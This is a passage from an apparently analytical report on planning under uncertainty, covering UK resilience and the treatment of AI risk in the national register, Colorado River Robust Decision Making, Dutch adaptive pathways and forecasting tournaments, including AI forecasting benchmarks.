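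After the Inquiry reported, the government reviewed national resilience and published a Resilience Action Plan in July 2025. It rejected one of the Inquiry's main recommendations, to stop making a single department responsible for preparing for emergencies that affect the whole country. Departments keep that role, but the Cabinet Office has written an operational plan for each catastrophic risk. According to the UK Government's *Module 1 Implementation Update* (July 2025), these plans give indicative thresholds at which the Cabinet Office would take over the response.

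A year later, *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026), an implementation report, described Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic exercise in British history, which had three core days. This time, the initial findings fed into a new pandemic strategy in March 2026. The Cabinet Office planned to publish a full report in winter 2026.

Progress on scenarios has been slower. The Cabinet Office is reviewing the method behind the National Security Risk Assessment, partly to consider using several scenarios for each risk, as the Royal Academy of Engineering recommended in 2021. It will apply the results from 2027. Until then, the register keeps one worst case for each risk, although the 2026 edition also includes eight linked scenarios.

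The National Capabilities Assessment is the government's internal check on whether it could cope with these worst cases. In 2026 it covered 23 response capabilities, and for the first time a dedicated team challenged the results, with support from the Government Office for Science. A parallel assessment of local preparedness has covered excess deaths, one of the weak points in Cygnus. Both address the Inquiry's complaint that risk assessment had become disconnected from what the country could do. But the national assessment measures preparedness against the reasonable worst-case scenarios, so a mistaken assumption in one of them could carry over into the assessment, as one did in Cygnus.

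### Artificial intelligence in the register

The government classes AI mainly as a chronic risk, meaning a continuous challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. The grid excludes chronic risks, but the UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 of them. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. The minister pointed to the chronic classification in a reply reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the July 2026 edition of the register kept that classification. Departments must still show how AI could worsen the sudden emergencies they are responsible for, for instance by making cyber attacks faster and easier to launch.

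*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, which pilots a capability assessment for AI emergencies, criticises the register for excluding novel risks by looking only two years ahead and setting a likelihood floor of 1 in 100,000. Those figures match the 2019 edition. The 2026 register looks five years ahead for accidents, and even a 1 in 1,000 estimate for an AI disaster would be well above the old floor. The larger obstacle is the register's classification of AI as a chronic risk, which means no department has to write and score a worst case for a sudden AI emergency. A reasonable argument for keeping that classification is that experts disagree so widely that any likelihood score could look more precise than it is. But the Inquiry's advice to give likelihood less weight applies here too, and a department can write a scenario without agreeing on its probability.

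The same paper calls the National Capabilities Assessment the only current British route to preparing for sudden AI emergencies. The route is narrow because officials test capabilities against worst cases from the existing system. The cyber scenarios would cover an AI-assisted cyber attack, but officials would have less reason to check whether anyone has the legal power to make a computing company shut down an out-of-control AI system.

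## Water planning in the Netherlands and the Colorado basin: plans that hold up across many futures

Britain's pandemic planners prepared for one worst case. Water planners have more reason to consider many futures, because dams, dikes and storm barriers have to work for 50 or 100 years in a climate nobody can predict precisely. On the Colorado River, analysts used Robust Decision Making to test plans against thousands of simulated futures. The Dutch government uses adaptive pathways, in which it sets out possible sequences of measures and moves from one measure to the next as conditions change. Planners using either method look for the conditions in which a plan fails, and leave some decisions until later.

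### Comparing plans by regret

Suppose a coastal city can build all its sea defences now, do little, or build in stages. The invented figures below show each plan's total cost in billions of euros, including flood damage, if the sea rises slowly, at a medium pace or fast. The figures in brackets show each plan's regret, which is how much more it costs than the cheapest plan in the same future.

| | Slow | Medium | Fast | Largest regret |
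|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build everything now | 10 (8) | 10 (2) | 10 (0) | 8 |
| Do little | 2 (0) | 9 (1) | 30 (20) | 20 |
| Build in stages | 5 (3) | 8 (0) | 13 (3) | 3 |

In the slow future, for example, doing little is cheapest at €2 billion, so building everything for €10 billion has a regret of €8 billion. A city that wants to minimize its largest regret should build in stages. Staging is the cheapest plan only in the medium future, but it is never more than €3 billion worse than the best choice.

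Probabilities still matter, although this calculation doesn't use them. If we ignore the medium future and call the chance of the fast one *p*, doing little costs 2(1 − *p*) + 30*p* on average, or 2 + 28*p*. Staging costs 5(1 − *p*) + 13*p*, or 5 + 8*p*. Doing little is therefore cheaper on average than staging if *p* is below 15 per cent. Building everything always costs 10, so it is cheaper on average than staging if *p* is above 62.5 per cent.

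The city can build in stages without settling its experts' disagreement if their estimates fall between 20 and 60 per cent. But if it has good evidence that the true figure is 5 per cent, staging will cost an extra €2 billion on average. The medium future weakens the case for doing little. If that future has a 50 per cent chance, doing little is cheaper than staging only when the fast future has less than a 5 per cent chance.

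The result also depends on which futures the city includes in the table. Without the fast future, the largest regrets would be 8 for building everything, 1 for doing little and 3 for staging, so doing little would win. If the city instead added an extreme future in which building everything cost 12, doing little 60 and staging 25, staging's largest regret would rise to 13 and building everything would win with 8. Choosing the futures is therefore a judgement about what is worth paying to avoid, even if nobody writes down a probability.

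### Thousands of futures on the Colorado

The Colorado River supplies nearly 40 million people and more than 4.5 million acres of farmland. A 1922 agreement divides 15 million acre-feet of its water a year equally between the four Upper Basin states (Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming) and the three Lower Basin states (Arizona, California and Nevada). An acre-foot is enough for about two average households for a year. A 1944 treaty allots Mexico another 1.5 million acre-feet a year.

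In January 2010 the seven states and the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that manages the river's main reservoirs, began a study of whether the river could meet these demands until 2060. Reclamation first had RAND assess whether Robust Decision Making would suit the basin. RAND's researchers joined the study team in January 2012, and the study came out that December.

*Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) describes the method as using computers to make better decisions instead of better predictions. Analysts begin by dividing the problem into four parts.

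| Part of the problem | What the Colorado study used |
|---|---|
| Uncertainties outside the planners' control | River flows from historical records, reconstructions of the ancient climate and climate models; six scenarios for demand; two for how the reservoirs operate |
| Policy levers | Urban and farm conservation, wastewater reuse, desalination and watershed management |
| Model linking the two | Reclamation's existing simulation of the river and 12 reservoirs, month by month |
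| Measures of success | Mainly the flow from the Upper to the Lower Basin, which should average at least 7.5 million acre-feet a year over any ten years, and the level of Lake Mead, which should stay above 1,000 feet |

The team combined 1,959 sequences of river flow with every pairing of demand and operation, which produced 23,508 futures. It then simulated existing policy in all of them and recorded where the policy failed.

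A water manager can do little with a list of thousands of failures, so an algorithm then searches for a short description of the futures in which the plan fails. This step is called scenario discovery. A good description covers most of the failures and few of the successes. Suppose a plan fails in 4,000 of 10,000 futures, and 3,000 of the 10,000 combine low rainfall with high demand. If the plan fails in 2,700 of those 3,000, "low rainfall and high demand" is a reliable warning, but it misses about a third of the failures.

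The Lower Basin was in danger when long-term flow at Lee Ferry, the measuring point between the two basins, averaged below 15 million acre-feet a year and there was also an eight-year drought with average flow below 13 million. The historical record already contained such conditions. All the climate projections were at least 2°F warmer than the past, and in those the Lower Basin could be in trouble even with slightly more rain and snow than the historical average. The Upper Basin's main danger was a decline in flow that appeared only in the climate projections.

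The share of simulated futures in which a plan fails depends on how many flow sequences the analysts chose to take from each source, so it is not the probability that the plan will fail. More sequences from the climate projections would probably have produced more failures in the Upper Basin. The two conditions for failure in the Lower Basin are more useful than this share, because hydrologists can debate how likely they are and managers can watch for them.

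### Revising the plan

The states and other interested parties put together four portfolios of projects. One prioritized a reliable supply and another the environment. An inclusive portfolio contained every project from both, and a common one contained only the projects they shared. In futures with declining flow, Lake Mead was critically low in the fewest years under the inclusive and reliability portfolios, which cost $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. The environmental portfolio protected the lake less well but cost $4.75 billion to $5.25 billion.

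Each portfolio listed projects in order of how much water they yielded per dollar, starting with the highest. Every year, a simulated manager checked the levels of Lake Mead and Lake Powell, the other main reservoir, and the river's flow over the previous five years. When these signposts fell below thresholds called triggers, the manager started the next project. The same portfolio could therefore lead to a lot of building in a dry future and very little in a wet one.

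Evan Bloom, one of the RAND researchers, later tried different triggers and found that those that started projects sooner prevented more failures but could also cost more. Bloom compared these adaptive plans with two fixed ones: keeping current management, which did badly in dry futures, and building everything regardless, which did badly in wet ones. The adaptive plans were more balanced, although they still led to too little construction in the driest futures and too much in the wettest.

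Bloom also modelled how a planner would learn which future was occurring. The planner starts in 2012 by giving a 25 per cent chance to a severe decline in flow, 50 per cent to a milder decline and 25 per cent to all other futures. Flow stays near its historical average until 2020 and then drops. By 2040 the planner has ruled out a future without decline, but still cannot be sure that the decline is severe. Planners using an adaptive plan may have to act on incomplete evidence for decades.

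Probabilities were useful here too. Bloom found that if the chance of a severe decline was about 30 per cent or more, none of the study's portfolios was likely to be enough. The basin would then need larger changes, such as water markets, new pricing or new technology.

### The Colorado's shortages since 2012

The study identified some projects the states could start without agreeing about the climate. Groves, Fischbach and Bloom (2012) report in *New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges* that urban conservation, farm conservation and groundwater desalination were consistently effective. The options with the least regret were later developed in the basin.

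These efforts did not prevent a crisis. *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022) describes the continuing drought as unexpectedly severe and long. By August 2026 Lake Powell and Lake Mead together held less water than at any time since Powell began filling in 1963, according to the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026). KANW's *Feds to impose new cuts on lower Colorado River states* (2026) reports a forecast that Powell will fall too low to generate electricity by spring 2027 unless conditions improve greatly.

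The seven states missed a federal deadline in February 2026 to agree on new rules for sharing the shortage, so the federal government imposed its own. KUNC's *Colorado is spared from mandatory cuts as feds finalize Colorado River rules* (2026) reports that the Lower Basin will lose 1.25 million acre-feet a year, while the Upper Basin faces no mandatory cuts. The framework lasts ten years, but Reclamation will probably reissue the details every two years. KANW reports that later cuts to the Lower Basin could reach 3 million acre-feet.

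Bloom had outlined a path for a basin with below-average flow and severe drought, much like conditions at the time. Managers following it would have secured 2.1 million acre-feet a year of new supply or savings by 2030. If the outlook had then worsened to a severe decline, they would have needed more than 3.6 million during the following decade. Much of the adjustment is now coming from compulsory cuts instead.

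The study's account of the danger has held up well, since a long drought has brought Lake Mead to a record low, but the study did much less to settle who should give up water. The analysts measured regret as the extra supply needed to keep Lake Mead at 1,000 feet, which is the same whether the water comes from Arizona's farms or Colorado's cities. Robust Decision Making is meant to help people agree on a plan when they disagree about the future, but the states mainly disagreed about their rights and obligations to each other, which more simulations could not resolve.

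### Tipping points in the Dutch delta

Dutch planning for climate change began with a worst case. In 2007 the government asked an expert group, the Second Delta Committee, how to keep the country safe and attractive for generations. A year later the committee proposed making flood standards ten times stricter, building a ring of floodgates and sluices around Rotterdam, and raising the level of the IJsselmeer, the country's largest lake, by 1.5 metres. Marchau and colleagues credit these bold proposals with winning political support. Officials then set up the Delta Programme, which covers flood protection, fresh water and climate-resilient land use, and replaced the worst case with a range of plausible scenarios.

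They also needed plans that would remain usable when the scenarios changed. In 2006 the national weather institute published new climate scenarios, and officials had to update the regulations and strategic plans based on the old ones. Researchers responded by first identifying the conditions that would cause failure, as in the Boston reservoir study, and then using scenarios only to estimate when those conditions would occur.

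A measure's adaptation tipping point is the point at which it stops being enough. If a dike can cope with one metre of sea-level rise, its tipping point is one metre. The sea might rise that far by 2080 in one scenario and by 2130 in another. New climate science may change these dates, but engineers do not have to recalculate what the dike can withstand.

Once planners know the tipping point of each measure, they can draw the possible routes as a kind of metro map. Each line is a measure and ends at its tipping point. Stations mark where planners can change to another measure. The map also shows dead ends, where an early choice rules out a later one or makes it very expensive.

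Marchau and colleagues illustrate the method with the Waas, an imaginary river with realistic features. Low water stops ships for an average of 29 days a year, and the target is about 7. Analysts tested four measures in 30 climate futures running from 2000 to 2100.

| Measure | Cost | When it stops meeting the target |
|---|---|---|
| Medium-sized ships | €40 million | 2004 in every future |
| Small-scale dredging | €15,000–20,000 a year | 2077 at the earliest; after 2100 in most futures |
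| Large-scale dredging | €180,000–220,000 a year | After 2100 in every future |
| Small ships | €40 million | After 2100 in every future |

The preferred plan starts with small-scale dredging, which is cheap and likely to work for most of the century. If the climate changes quickly, planners can switch to large-scale dredging or small ships. They can also combine the dredging with medium-sized ships, which are almost useless alone. The combination meets the target until 2100 even under the most severe climate scenario. To keep these options available, the authorities monitor low flows, find sites for dredged soil and later require shipping companies to replace old vessels with smaller ones.

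The real programme works in a similar way. Near Nijmegen, the government built a bypass for the river Waal that the present climate does not require, because housing might otherwise have spread over the land. The ministry in the earlier data-centre example similarly reserved land and power for the second half of its build. In both cases, the government pays a little now to keep a later choice available.

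### Signposts and triggers

An adaptive plan works only if somebody notices changing conditions early enough for planners to choose, design and build the next measure before the tipping point. If a replacement barrier takes 25 years to build, a warning 10 years before the old one becomes inadequate is too late.

Triggers can be specific, as in the plan for Amsterdam's Schiphol airport that Marchau and colleagues use as an example. The airport depends heavily on the airline KLM. If KLM moves a quarter of its flights elsewhere, the airport should attract other carriers. If it moves half, the airport should redesign its terminal for passengers who start or end their journeys there. If it moves 80 per cent or more, the airport should reassess the whole plan.

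Marchau and colleagues acknowledge that an adaptive plan may cost more than a fixed one if conditions never require a change, and that decades of monitoring can be expensive. Politicians may also resist committing in advance to what they will do when a trigger is reached.

Changes in river flow are harder to detect than changes in airline schedules. Flow varies so much from year to year that it could take 30 to 40 years of measurements to show that climate change had raised the Rhine's peak flows, even if the change was rapid. Researchers have suggested using a decline in summer flow as the signpost instead, because it may give an earlier warning. So the best signpost is sometimes a different quantity from the one named in the policy target.

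The Dutch government gives this work to a Signal Group of experts from research institutes and government agencies. Each year the group advises the delta commissioner, who heads the programme. It looks for changes that scientists have measured and can explain, and that are likely to have effects soon. According to the Delta Programme's *The approach*, the group warned that sea-level rise might be accelerating, and in response the minister launched a long-term research programme into it in 2019.

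Some measures have no clear tipping point. The Netherlands protects much of its coast by adding sand offshore, and it can add more each year as the sea rises, so planners do not need to set a date for switching to another measure. Planners also tried to work out when the existing freshwater measures would stop being enough, but had to put the work on hold. The government's objectives were too vague to define what counts as failure, and a measure has no tipping point until that is decided.

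### The six-yearly reviews

The Dutch government reviews its main water decisions every six years and its flood standards every twelve. Rijksoverheid's *Deltaprogramma 2021* (2020), the government's summary of the first review, said the country was on the right course but had to move faster. It also called for changes to the decision on fresh water, and for research into the difficult choices that a rising sea could force after 2050.

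The second review began in mid-2023 and reached the minister on 7 September 2026. Delta commissioner Co Verdaas concluded that the country could no longer carry on as before. According to DutchNews' *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns* (2026), the Netherlands spends just over €11 billion a year, about 1 per cent of its national income, on flood defences, fresh water and climate adaptation. Verdaas said the share had to rise to at least 2 per cent, and that even this would not prevent all damage.

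The review calls for new pumps at IJmuiden (around €2 billion, by one estimate) so that river water can still reach the sea as levels rise. It also calls for the country to start preparing to replace the Maeslant barrier, the storm gates that protect the Rotterdam area. In the most vulnerable areas, land use will have to change, and farmers may need to grow different crops as salt water spreads inland.

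The Maeslant barrier shows how a tipping point can arrive before a structure physically fails. *Onderhoud stormvloedkeringen loopt achter en dat leidt tot zorgen*, a report by the Dutch current-affairs programme EenVandaag, explains that a higher sea would force the barrier to close more often, and ships cannot enter or leave the port while it is shut. The limit may therefore depend on how many closures Rotterdam's port can tolerate, and setting it is partly a political decision.

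The move towards changing land use is also relevant to a known weakness of pathways, which is that planners tend to put small improvements first and leave major changes until later. Marchau and colleagues warn that every improvement to the existing system makes a major change harder, because it adds to the investment that a later government would have to abandon. The second review at least identifies places where engineering will not be enough, but it does not show that governments will act there before a disaster forces them to.

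The approach has spread beyond water. Rijksoverheid's *Volgende stap om Nederland weerbaar te houden bij klimaatverandering* (2026) describes a draft national strategy in which every ministry has mapped its options up to 2100. How fast the climate changes will determine when each choice comes up.

### Decisions, delays and money

The Delta Programme has led to decisions. It records that new flood standards from 2014 became law in 2017. In a 2013 survey of 645 people, 72 per cent agreed that the programme had succeeded in connecting short-term decisions with long-term goals. But the account of the programme in Marchau and colleagues comes largely from officials who helped to run it. The formal evaluation in 2016 also found it too early to judge how much adaptivity helped in carrying out the plans. The evidence for Robust Decision Making is incomplete too. Lempert, one of its developers, lists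 a fuller evaluation of its effects among the remaining tasks.

The Dutch have had more trouble building their freshwater measures than planning them. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Concerns about Freshwater* (2026) examined measures from the first phase of the freshwater programme (2015 to 2021) and found that nearly three-quarters were late. Those for the main rivers and lakes were late by an average of three years. Spending reached €513 million, 40 per cent over the original budget. The auditors were especially concerned because the minister had considered these measures easy.

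If a measure in a pathway arrives three years late, the previous one may reach its tipping point with nothing ready to replace it. The auditors recommended more specific objectives for freshwater shortages, which would also help planners identify those tipping points. The auditors also found that measures often stayed on schedule when the minister shared the cost and regional authorities joined the planning early.

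Funding is also a problem. The government created a separate Delta Fund to protect long-term water spending from short-term politics. According to Omroep Archipel's *Provincie vraagt Rijk om oplossing voor tekort van 12 miljard euro*, the province of South Holland says the fund needs about €40 billion up to 2050 and has €28 billion. The second review concluded that more action was needed but could not require ministers to fund it, and weeks later, in October 2026, the infrastructure minister reduced funding for water quality and drought measures. Nieuws.nl's *Karremans bezweert gepauzeerde projecten later weer te hervatten* reports that regional water authorities will have to take responsibility for the affected projects.

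Existing defences also need attention. EenVandaag reports that two of the six Dutch storm surge barriers did not meet legal safety requirements in 2025, partly because of a maintenance backlog. A route map that assumes a barrier will work until the sea reaches a certain level is too optimistic if the barrier's software is already due for replacement.

### The time and models these methods need

The Colorado study took almost three years. The second Dutch review took a little over three, about half of the six-year cycle. That pace is tolerable for sea-level rise because planners have decades to respond. A ministry facing a decision in six weeks would need a much simpler method.

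Planners can use a simpler version. Marchau and colleagues say that teams often sketch tipping points and routes from expert judgement before building detailed models. Experts may be able to say that one measure will last longer than another even if they cannot give a date. A regret table like the city's also takes little time to calculate once people have agreed on the figures. But a team that uses only the simpler version loses the chance to discover a combination of conditions that none of the experts had thought of.

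Full Robust Decision Making also needs a usable model of how actions lead to results. The Colorado team started with one, because Reclamation already used a simulation of the river for long-term planning. The model could estimate how an extra million acre-feet would affect Lake Mead, and its basic physics was not in dispute.

Models of technological change are less well founded. In 2016 Edmundo Molina-Perez built a fairly simple one to compare seven international policies for spreading clean energy, using the same method. It combined 12 versions of the climate's response with 300 sets of assumptions about technology, giving 3,600 futures. No policy worked in all of them, and in most of those where clean technology was hard to transfer to poorer countries, no policy met both the climate and the cost targets.

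That is a useful warning about which assumption matters, but it depends on the model's account of how invention responds to prices, subsidies and past research. Running more futures tests different values within that account and cannot show whether the account is right. If the field has several models worth trusting, analysts can compare them, as the Colorado team did with its sources of river flow. If it has none, planners have to rely on written scenarios and expert judgement, as the pilot assessment for AI emergencies does.

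## Forecasting tournaments in American and British intelligence

Experts can also express their judgement as probabilities. In September 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, began a tournament to find the best way to produce them. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had already collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, and reported in 2005 that they were overconfident and struggled to beat simple statistical models. But *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) points out that he had promised them anonymity, so there were no public winners or losers. IARPA wanted to know how accurate people could be when competing.

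Five university-based teams took part. Each recruited its own forecasters and devised its own way of combining their answers, but all answered the same questions from the intelligence agencies, on subjects ranging from the price of Brent crude oil to clashes between China and Japan. A typical question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before 1 January 2012. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) analysed the 199 questions from the first two years. These stayed open for 102 days on average and 418 at most, so the tournament mainly tested forecasts a few months ahead.

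The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers at the University of Pennsylvania, won. It began with 2,246 volunteers and paid those who answered enough questions $150 for the first year, regardless of accuracy. Paying the forecasters therefore cost at most about $337,000 that year, not counting the researchers who ran the project. A randomly chosen control group worked alone and without training. The project's best method of combining forecasts beat the simple average of this group's forecasts by 60 per cent and the other teams by 40 per cent.

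### The Brier score

IARPA judged the teams by their Brier scores. The Brier score is the squared gap between a forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster gives Berlusconi a 90 per cent chance of leaving office by the deadline. The score is (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, if he leaves by then and (0.9 − 0)², or 0.81, if he doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50 per cent gets 0.25.

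Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Someone who thinks an event has a 70 per cent chance and reports 70 per cent can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21, where lower is better. Reporting 100 per cent would raise the expected score to 0.30, and reporting 50 per cent would raise it to 0.25.

The tournament averaged each forecaster's scores over all the days a question was open, which rewarded people for changing their minds early. If an event happens, a forecaster who stays at 60 per cent throughout scores 0.16, while one who moves from 60 to 90 per cent halfway through scores 0.085 (lower is better).

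A good score requires both calibration and resolution. Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they call 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time. They have good resolution if they give much higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. A weather forecaster who announces the city's average chance of rain every morning is well calibrated but has no resolution, so the forecasts don't help anyone tell which days will be wet.

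### Training, teams and superforecasters

The project tested its methods by randomly assigning volunteers to them. One group took a 45-minute course on checking how often similar events had happened before, averaging several estimates and watching for overconfidence. The course improved accuracy by about 10 per cent, and the benefit lasted through a forecasting season of eight to ten months. Working in online teams of up to 25, where members shared news and criticised each other's reasoning, improved accuracy by a similar amount over working alone. Tetlock and colleagues attribute roughly another 10 per cent of the project's lead over its rivals to recruiting and keeping better forecasters.

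After the first year, the project put the top 2 per cent of its forecasters, 60 people it called superforecasters, in five elite teams. The table gives average Brier scores in the second year for questions open at least a month. Mellers and colleagues use a version of the score that runs from 0 to 2, so the figures here are half the published ones.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
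|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Alone, trained | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| Team, no training | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| Team, trained | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

Superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week of a question as untrained people working alone were in the last. Their results didn't slip back towards the average after the first year, as they should have if those results had been luck. They also worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question against 1.6 in ordinary teams. Since the project chose them for their record and then gave them a flattering title and able colleagues, the comparison can't separate the effect of talent from the effects of effort and good colleagues. A government that selects its best forecasters but gives them no time to revise their estimates should expect a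 smaller gain.

The largest single improvement, 35 per cent over a simple average, came from how the project combined forecasts. Its algorithm gave more weight to people with good records and to recent estimates, then moved the result further from 50 per cent. The project added the last step because forecasters often have different evidence. If ten people each say 70 per cent for partly different reasons, their combined evidence may justify a higher figure. Squaring the odds, for example, would turn 70 per cent into about 84.

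None of this prevented surprises. In 2011, forecasters estimated the chance of a lethal confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started near 20 per cent, the usual rate for such events over four months, and lowered their estimates as time passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 0.72 on this question, worse than the 0.655 of untrained people working alone. The result is also of little use for judging the risk of a naval war, which is probably what an official reading the forecast would have cared about.

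### The platforms governments built

The American agencies had been running their own experiment since 2010, the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, in which staff traded points on future events over a classified network. If a contract paying 1 point for a North Korean nuclear test traded at 0.60, the price implied about a 60 per cent chance of a test. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that 4,300 people made an estimated 190,000 forecasts on the market, and that these were more accurate than the predictions in traditional intelligence reports.

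Hardly anyone used the forecasts. One interviewee estimated that 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports cited the market while it ran. The National Intelligence Council, which coordinates long-term analysis, took charge of the market and then handed it back to IARPA, whose leaders decided that running a mature system was not a research agency's job. Funding ran out in 2020. The Good Judgment Project's training material circulated among analysts, but no interviewee knew of any attempt to include forecasts from polls like the project's in finished reports.

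Britain started its own platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020. In its first year, 1,300 people from 41 government departments and several allied countries made more than 10,000 forecasts, according to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021). About 200 took part each month. Forecasters had 30 to 40 questions open at any time, on subjects such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan or the extent of Arctic sea ice, and could use only public information. They are anonymous, can vote for each other's comments and can attend seminars on the topics. Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar* describes the platform's purpose as improving analysis, especially of longer-range events that the current crisis pushes down the agenda.

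The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, the office behind Cosmic Bazaar, later worked with INFER, an American public platform now called the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The initiative's *INFER x Cosmic Bazaar Collaboration* lists joint questions that closed at the start of 2024, on biofuels, artificial intelligence and the future of the internet. The plan was to look for early warnings and for disagreements between the two platforms' forecasters.

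Perry World House (2022), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, called Cosmic Bazaar a success and reported that the National Intelligence Council would try crowd forecasting again. However, the figures for Cosmic Bazaar measure participation, which was also high in the American market, and don't show whether the forecasts changed any minister's decisions.

### Why officials ignored accurate forecasts

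Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 American national security professionals, from regional analysts to a national security adviser, who knew the forecasting programmes. They sorted the answers by five possible obstacles, and most interviewees mentioned more than one.

| Obstacle | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% |
| Decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities | 56% |
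| Doubt or ignorance about accuracy | 48% |
| Difficulty of use | 8% |
| Lack of transparency | 8% |

Part of the bureaucratic problem was that no office was responsible for getting the agencies to adopt new analytical tools. One interviewee remarked that "when everyone is responsible for something, no one is responsible". Analysts also had reasons not to take part. A crowd forecast gives a junior analyst's view as much weight as a senior one's, and a numerical record shows who was wrong.

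Some decision-makers didn't find the numbers useful. One interviewee said that most important foreign policy choices don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20 or 40 per cent. Another thought the designers had made analysis "more accurate rather than more useful". This criticism is fair for many questions, but not for every decision. In the earlier data-centre example, the ministry should build everything at once only if the chance of rapid AI progress is above two-thirds, so a revision from 60 to 75 per cent would reverse its decision, although one from 20 to 40 per cent would not. Officials who work out the threshold first can tell whether a forecast is worth commissioning.

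Most of the interviewees who mentioned lack of interest thought a senior supporter could solve it, since analysts would cite the forecasts if someone important asked to see them. Sixty per cent of all interviewees favoured requiring analysts to mention crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them. Others feared analysts would treat this as a formality. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* proposes including forecasts in regular intelligence briefings and adopting a set procedure for turning policy questions into ones that forecasters can answer.

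The interviews record what informed people believed, so they can't establish which obstacle did the most harm. The researchers also drew the sample mostly from their own contacts. Still, the history of the prediction market supports the first explanation, because the market closed for lack of an owner after its forecasts had proved accurate.

### Accuracy after 5, 10 and 25 years

The tournament's questions rarely ran beyond a year, while much government planning extends 10 or 20 years ahead. Evidence about forecasting accuracy over such periods is scarce, partly because old forecasts are often too vague to score. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* finds that this problem is often worse for long-range forecasts.

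One exception is a set of questions that Tetlock put to specialists in 1988 and 1997 and could not fully score until 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, deliberately asked about things that change slowly. In both years they asked how likely each of 21 countries or groups was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also asked 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions would secede. Thirteen forecasters took part in the first round and 34 in the second.

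The table compares their Brier scores, on the 0 to 1 scale, with those of a formula that gave every case the actual rate of change for the period. The formula had an unfair advantage, since nobody in 1997 could have known that rate.

| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New nuclear powers** | | | |
| Formula | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Non-specialists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
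| **Borders and secession** | | | |
| Formula | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Non-specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

Nuclear specialists could tell likely cases from unlikely ones even over 25 years. They gave an average probability of 72 per cent to the countries that went on to declare themselves nuclear powers, and 9 per cent to those that didn't. Non-specialists gave averages of 52 and 13 per cent. In forecasts about borders, specialists did no better than non-specialists, and errors grew two and a half times as fast as in forecasts about nuclear weapons.

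This study is weak evidence for long-range forecasting in general. Only three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, became declared nuclear powers, so the specialists' success depends on a handful of cases. They spent about a minute on each country and had to answer in steps of 10 per cent, so 65 per cent of all answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues also say they chose easy questions in a quiet period of history. A subject qualified only if it changed in fewer than a quarter of cases over 25 years. The study offers some encouragement to a ministry planning for borders or nuclear weapons, but very little to one buying AI chips.

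The forecasters also tended to raise their estimates too slowly as the period lengthened. If an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening in five years and the risk stays constant, the chance is 36 per cent over 10 years and 67 per cent over 25. An official can check a set of forecasts for this error without knowing anything about the subject.

### Forecasts for eight dollars

Until recently, a ministry that wanted good forecasts needed a crowd or a specialist firm. In July 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander, in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, described asking a commercial AI system for the chance that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. The system gave an estimate of 7 per cent, with 212 sources, in five minutes and for $8. Alexander contrasts this with paying a human team tens of thousands of dollars for several weeks' work. A rival system gave 8.8 per cent and a human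 superforecaster gave 5 to 10. All three estimates could be wrong, and nobody can score them until 2040.

Larger comparisons use questions that can be answered sooner. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, bases half its score on statistical series such as economic data and half on questions from prediction platforms. According to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, by July 2026 a system from Cassi AI was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall and ranked above them on the platform questions. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were also too close to the superforecasters to tell apart statistically. Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that none exists, and the institute describes the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

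Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the tournament's winning project, had already objected to this kind of comparison. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that the human baseline dates from a single exercise in 2024. AI systems now answer different questions, so comparing them with that baseline requires a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Many questions concern financial data, sport or weather, where quick access to data helps. The company also says that when many systems are tested frequently, one of them has a good chance of winning by luck, and that the benchmark leaves out teamwork, revised forecasts and choosing good questions.

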